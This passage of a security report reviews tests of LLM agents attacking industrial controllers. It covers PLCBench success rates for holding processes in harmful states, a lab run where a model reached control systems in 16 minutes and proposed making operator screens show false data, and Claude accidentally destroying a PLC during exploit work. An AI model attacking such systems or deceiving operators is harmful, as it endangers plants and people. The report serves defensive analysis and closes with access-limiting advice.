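*PLCBench* comes close to measuring that second half. Zhou and colleagues gave LLM agents a network connection to a PLC, a description of the process, a harmful goal and some feedback from the process. The agents had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which of its values to change. They had up to an hour and 100 actions.

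The researchers combined four commercial PLCs with four simulated processes and five language models, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 240 runs. An attack succeeded only if the process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds. Software outside the agent checked this using recorded data rather than the agent's own account.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
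| Read a value | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Agents mostly failed at two points. In 98 runs they never read a value, nearly always because they could not communicate with two of the four PLCs. In another 62 they changed a relevant value but could not maintain the harmful state, because the control logic counteracted their changes or the goal required several quantities to be correct at the same time.

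GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models succeeded in 5 to 15 each. GPT 5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 runs and reached the goal in 38 of them. The other models together changed one in 97 runs and reached the goal in 37. Proctor's word "cheap" therefore fits the strongest model in this test but not the others. Models stronger than GPT 5.5 were available by December 2026.

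Success also depended on the process. After changing a relevant value, agents succeeded in 25 of 34 runs on a single tank but only 11 of 33 on four connected tanks. A large plant has many more connected variables, so it might be even harder.

An agent can reach a harmful state in *PLCBench* without causing damage. In the single-tank process, the agent had to keep the tank more than 85% full, while the protection forced the level down only at 90%. In this report's tank, that would be like holding the water at 4.4 metres. Nothing overflows, but if the outlet then closes, the water reaches the switch in about 20 seconds instead of five minutes.

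The test also had no operators. Agents could experiment on the running process for an hour, but in a real control room somebody might notice the changing values. Zhou and colleagues did not test equipment damage, effects on a whole plant or the defences they propose.

One comparison is especially relevant to learned models. In 90 runs, the researchers gave agents additional measurements, the state of the control loops and a short summary of recent values. They compared these with 90 matching runs that had only the basic feedback:

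| Information | Changed a relevant value | Held the harmful state | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 86 | 38 | 44.2% |
| Additional | 89 | 57 | 64.0% |

The additional data hardly affected whether agents could change a relevant value, but it helped them turn that change into a lasting effect. A historian stores similar data.

### Sixteen minutes in a test factory

*PLCBench* starts after the break-in, but Booz Allen, a US consulting company, tested the earlier steps in an isolated laboratory with hundreds of IT and OT devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. Pogorelec reports that AI models met all eight attack objectives, given only the network ranges and no engineering documents or guidance about OT. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to taking action in the control zone, whereas the attackers at the Polish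 heating plant had explored its network for a week.

The models showed some understanding of the equipment. One recognised that a protective relay, which opens breakers when it detects an electrical fault, was critical to safety. Another took over an operator's screen after its first attempt had no effect. It also found a server with open connections to 14 OT devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Without anyone explaining the plant to it, the model noted that it could send these devices commands while making "the operator screens lie" by showing false data.

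Security tools slowed the models down or flagged unusual activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting once prevented a motor from starting remotely. But the models often found another way. Pogorelec writes that they mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster than the several specialists who used to need days for it.

The test provides less evidence about process knowledge, because the models had to wait for a person's approval before anything physical happened, and moving a robotic arm does not require an attacker to overcome a controller that is holding a level or temperature. Evidence from a real intrusion is also more modest. In May 2026, Dragos reported that an attacker had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management system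 as a route towards OT, but investigators found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

Defenders can also use AI to save time. The US national laboratory PNNL (2026) reported that its ALOHA software needed three hours to help defend a simulated water treatment plant against an attack with more than 100 steps. Reconstructing such an attack typically takes weeks. This helps a plant prepare, but people may not have time to approve each response during a 16-minute attack. Forescout recommends deciding in advance which responses software may carry out alone and how to reverse them.

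### A controller destroyed by mistake

Forescout's own experiment, published in September 2026, gives the sceptics more support. Its researchers already had a working attack on one PLC and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model. Claude succeeded, but only after the researchers corrected false leads and supplied details of the PLC's software. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have been faster and cheaper without AI. The version of Claude used in the experiment was no longer among the strongest models by December.

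The researchers then asked Claude to extend the attack. One attempt wrote to the wrong part of memory and accidentally disabled the PLC permanently. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) recorded the event in a database of AI incidents. The damage was limited to a single controller in a security test.

An attacker seeking hidden control of a process would have lost it at that moment, although one who only wanted to break equipment would have been satisfied. The mistake is also a warning for plants that use agents themselves. Forescout considers an authorised agent taking the wrong action a more immediate risk than an agent deciding to attack a controller.

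### How much of the barrier is left

Of these results, *PLCBench* is the most relevant to Wylie's point about process knowledge. It shows that an agent can acquire some of this knowledge during the attack, at least in small simulated processes. But the researchers told the agents which condition to cause, whereas a real attacker must first work out what would harm the plant. Stuxnet's makers, for example, had to know what the centrifuge rotors could not withstand. Wearing out equipment slowly without alerting anyone is also much harder than keeping a tank too full for 30 seconds.

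Forescout's broken PLC supports Wylie's point about test equipment, since trial and error can destroy hardware and an attacker therefore needs spares. The agents in *PLCBench* experimented on the target instead, but they had no operators to hide from. The August advisory says that attackers are refining their techniques against specific PLC models and may be changing values in exposed controllers partly to test what they can do. They may therefore be using poorly protected plants as test equipment for attacks on others.

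The Booz Allen results concern access and speed more than either of Wylie's two limits. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published test in which an AI agent broke into a network, held a real process in a dangerous state, and had to get past both operators and an independent safety system. The barrier is therefore lower than in 2025, especially for simple disruption, but nobody has shown that it is gone for carefully planned physical damage.

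### What a connected model can give an attacker

Whatever remains of the barrier in general may not protect a plant with a connected model. The model's server can hold much of what an intruder would otherwise have to discover:

| What the attacker needs | Where a connected model may supply it | How the company can limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Which value to change | The list of variables that an LLM agent uses | List only the values the model needs |
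| How the process responds | Copies of historian data | Supply only the necessary measurements |
| What shuts the process down | Control logic and alarm limits among an assistant's documents | Leave them out unless the task requires them |
| Somewhere to practise | The simulator that trained a reinforcement-learning controller | Store it away from the model's server |
| A way to send commands | The model's write access | Allow a single setpoint, with limits in the PLC |

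The simulator is easy to overlook, but an attacker could practise on a stolen copy without breaking anything or being noticed. The copy could show how the process reacts to a harmful setpoint, though it would not replace a physical PLC.

Using one common protocol can also remove the difficulty that stopped most of the unsuccessful agents in *PLCBench*. In another test, Zhou and colleagues replaced the four PLCs with a software version that used a single protocol. All 60 runs then changed a relevant value, compared with 137 of 240 on the real PLCs, and half of the 60 held the harmful state. A plant that connects its model to many makes of controller through one server may make an intruder's task easier in a similar way.

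Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping detailed process data separate from permission to change values. The company can follow this advice completely with an advisory model, but not with a closed-loop model, which needs both. Even then, it can keep both kinds of access narrow.

They also warn against treating unfamiliar protocols and scarce documentation as lasting protection. A limit in the PLC, such as the tank's maximum setpoint of 3.4 metres, does not depend on what the attacker knows, but it does need an accurate level sensor.

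Benny Czarny, who heads the security company OPSWAT, draws a similar lesson from the August advisory. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) that AI makes the problem more urgent, but that the answer is to "stop giving attackers a path to the critical system". A model with write access to a controller is such a path, so the company using the model has to protect it as carefully as the controller.
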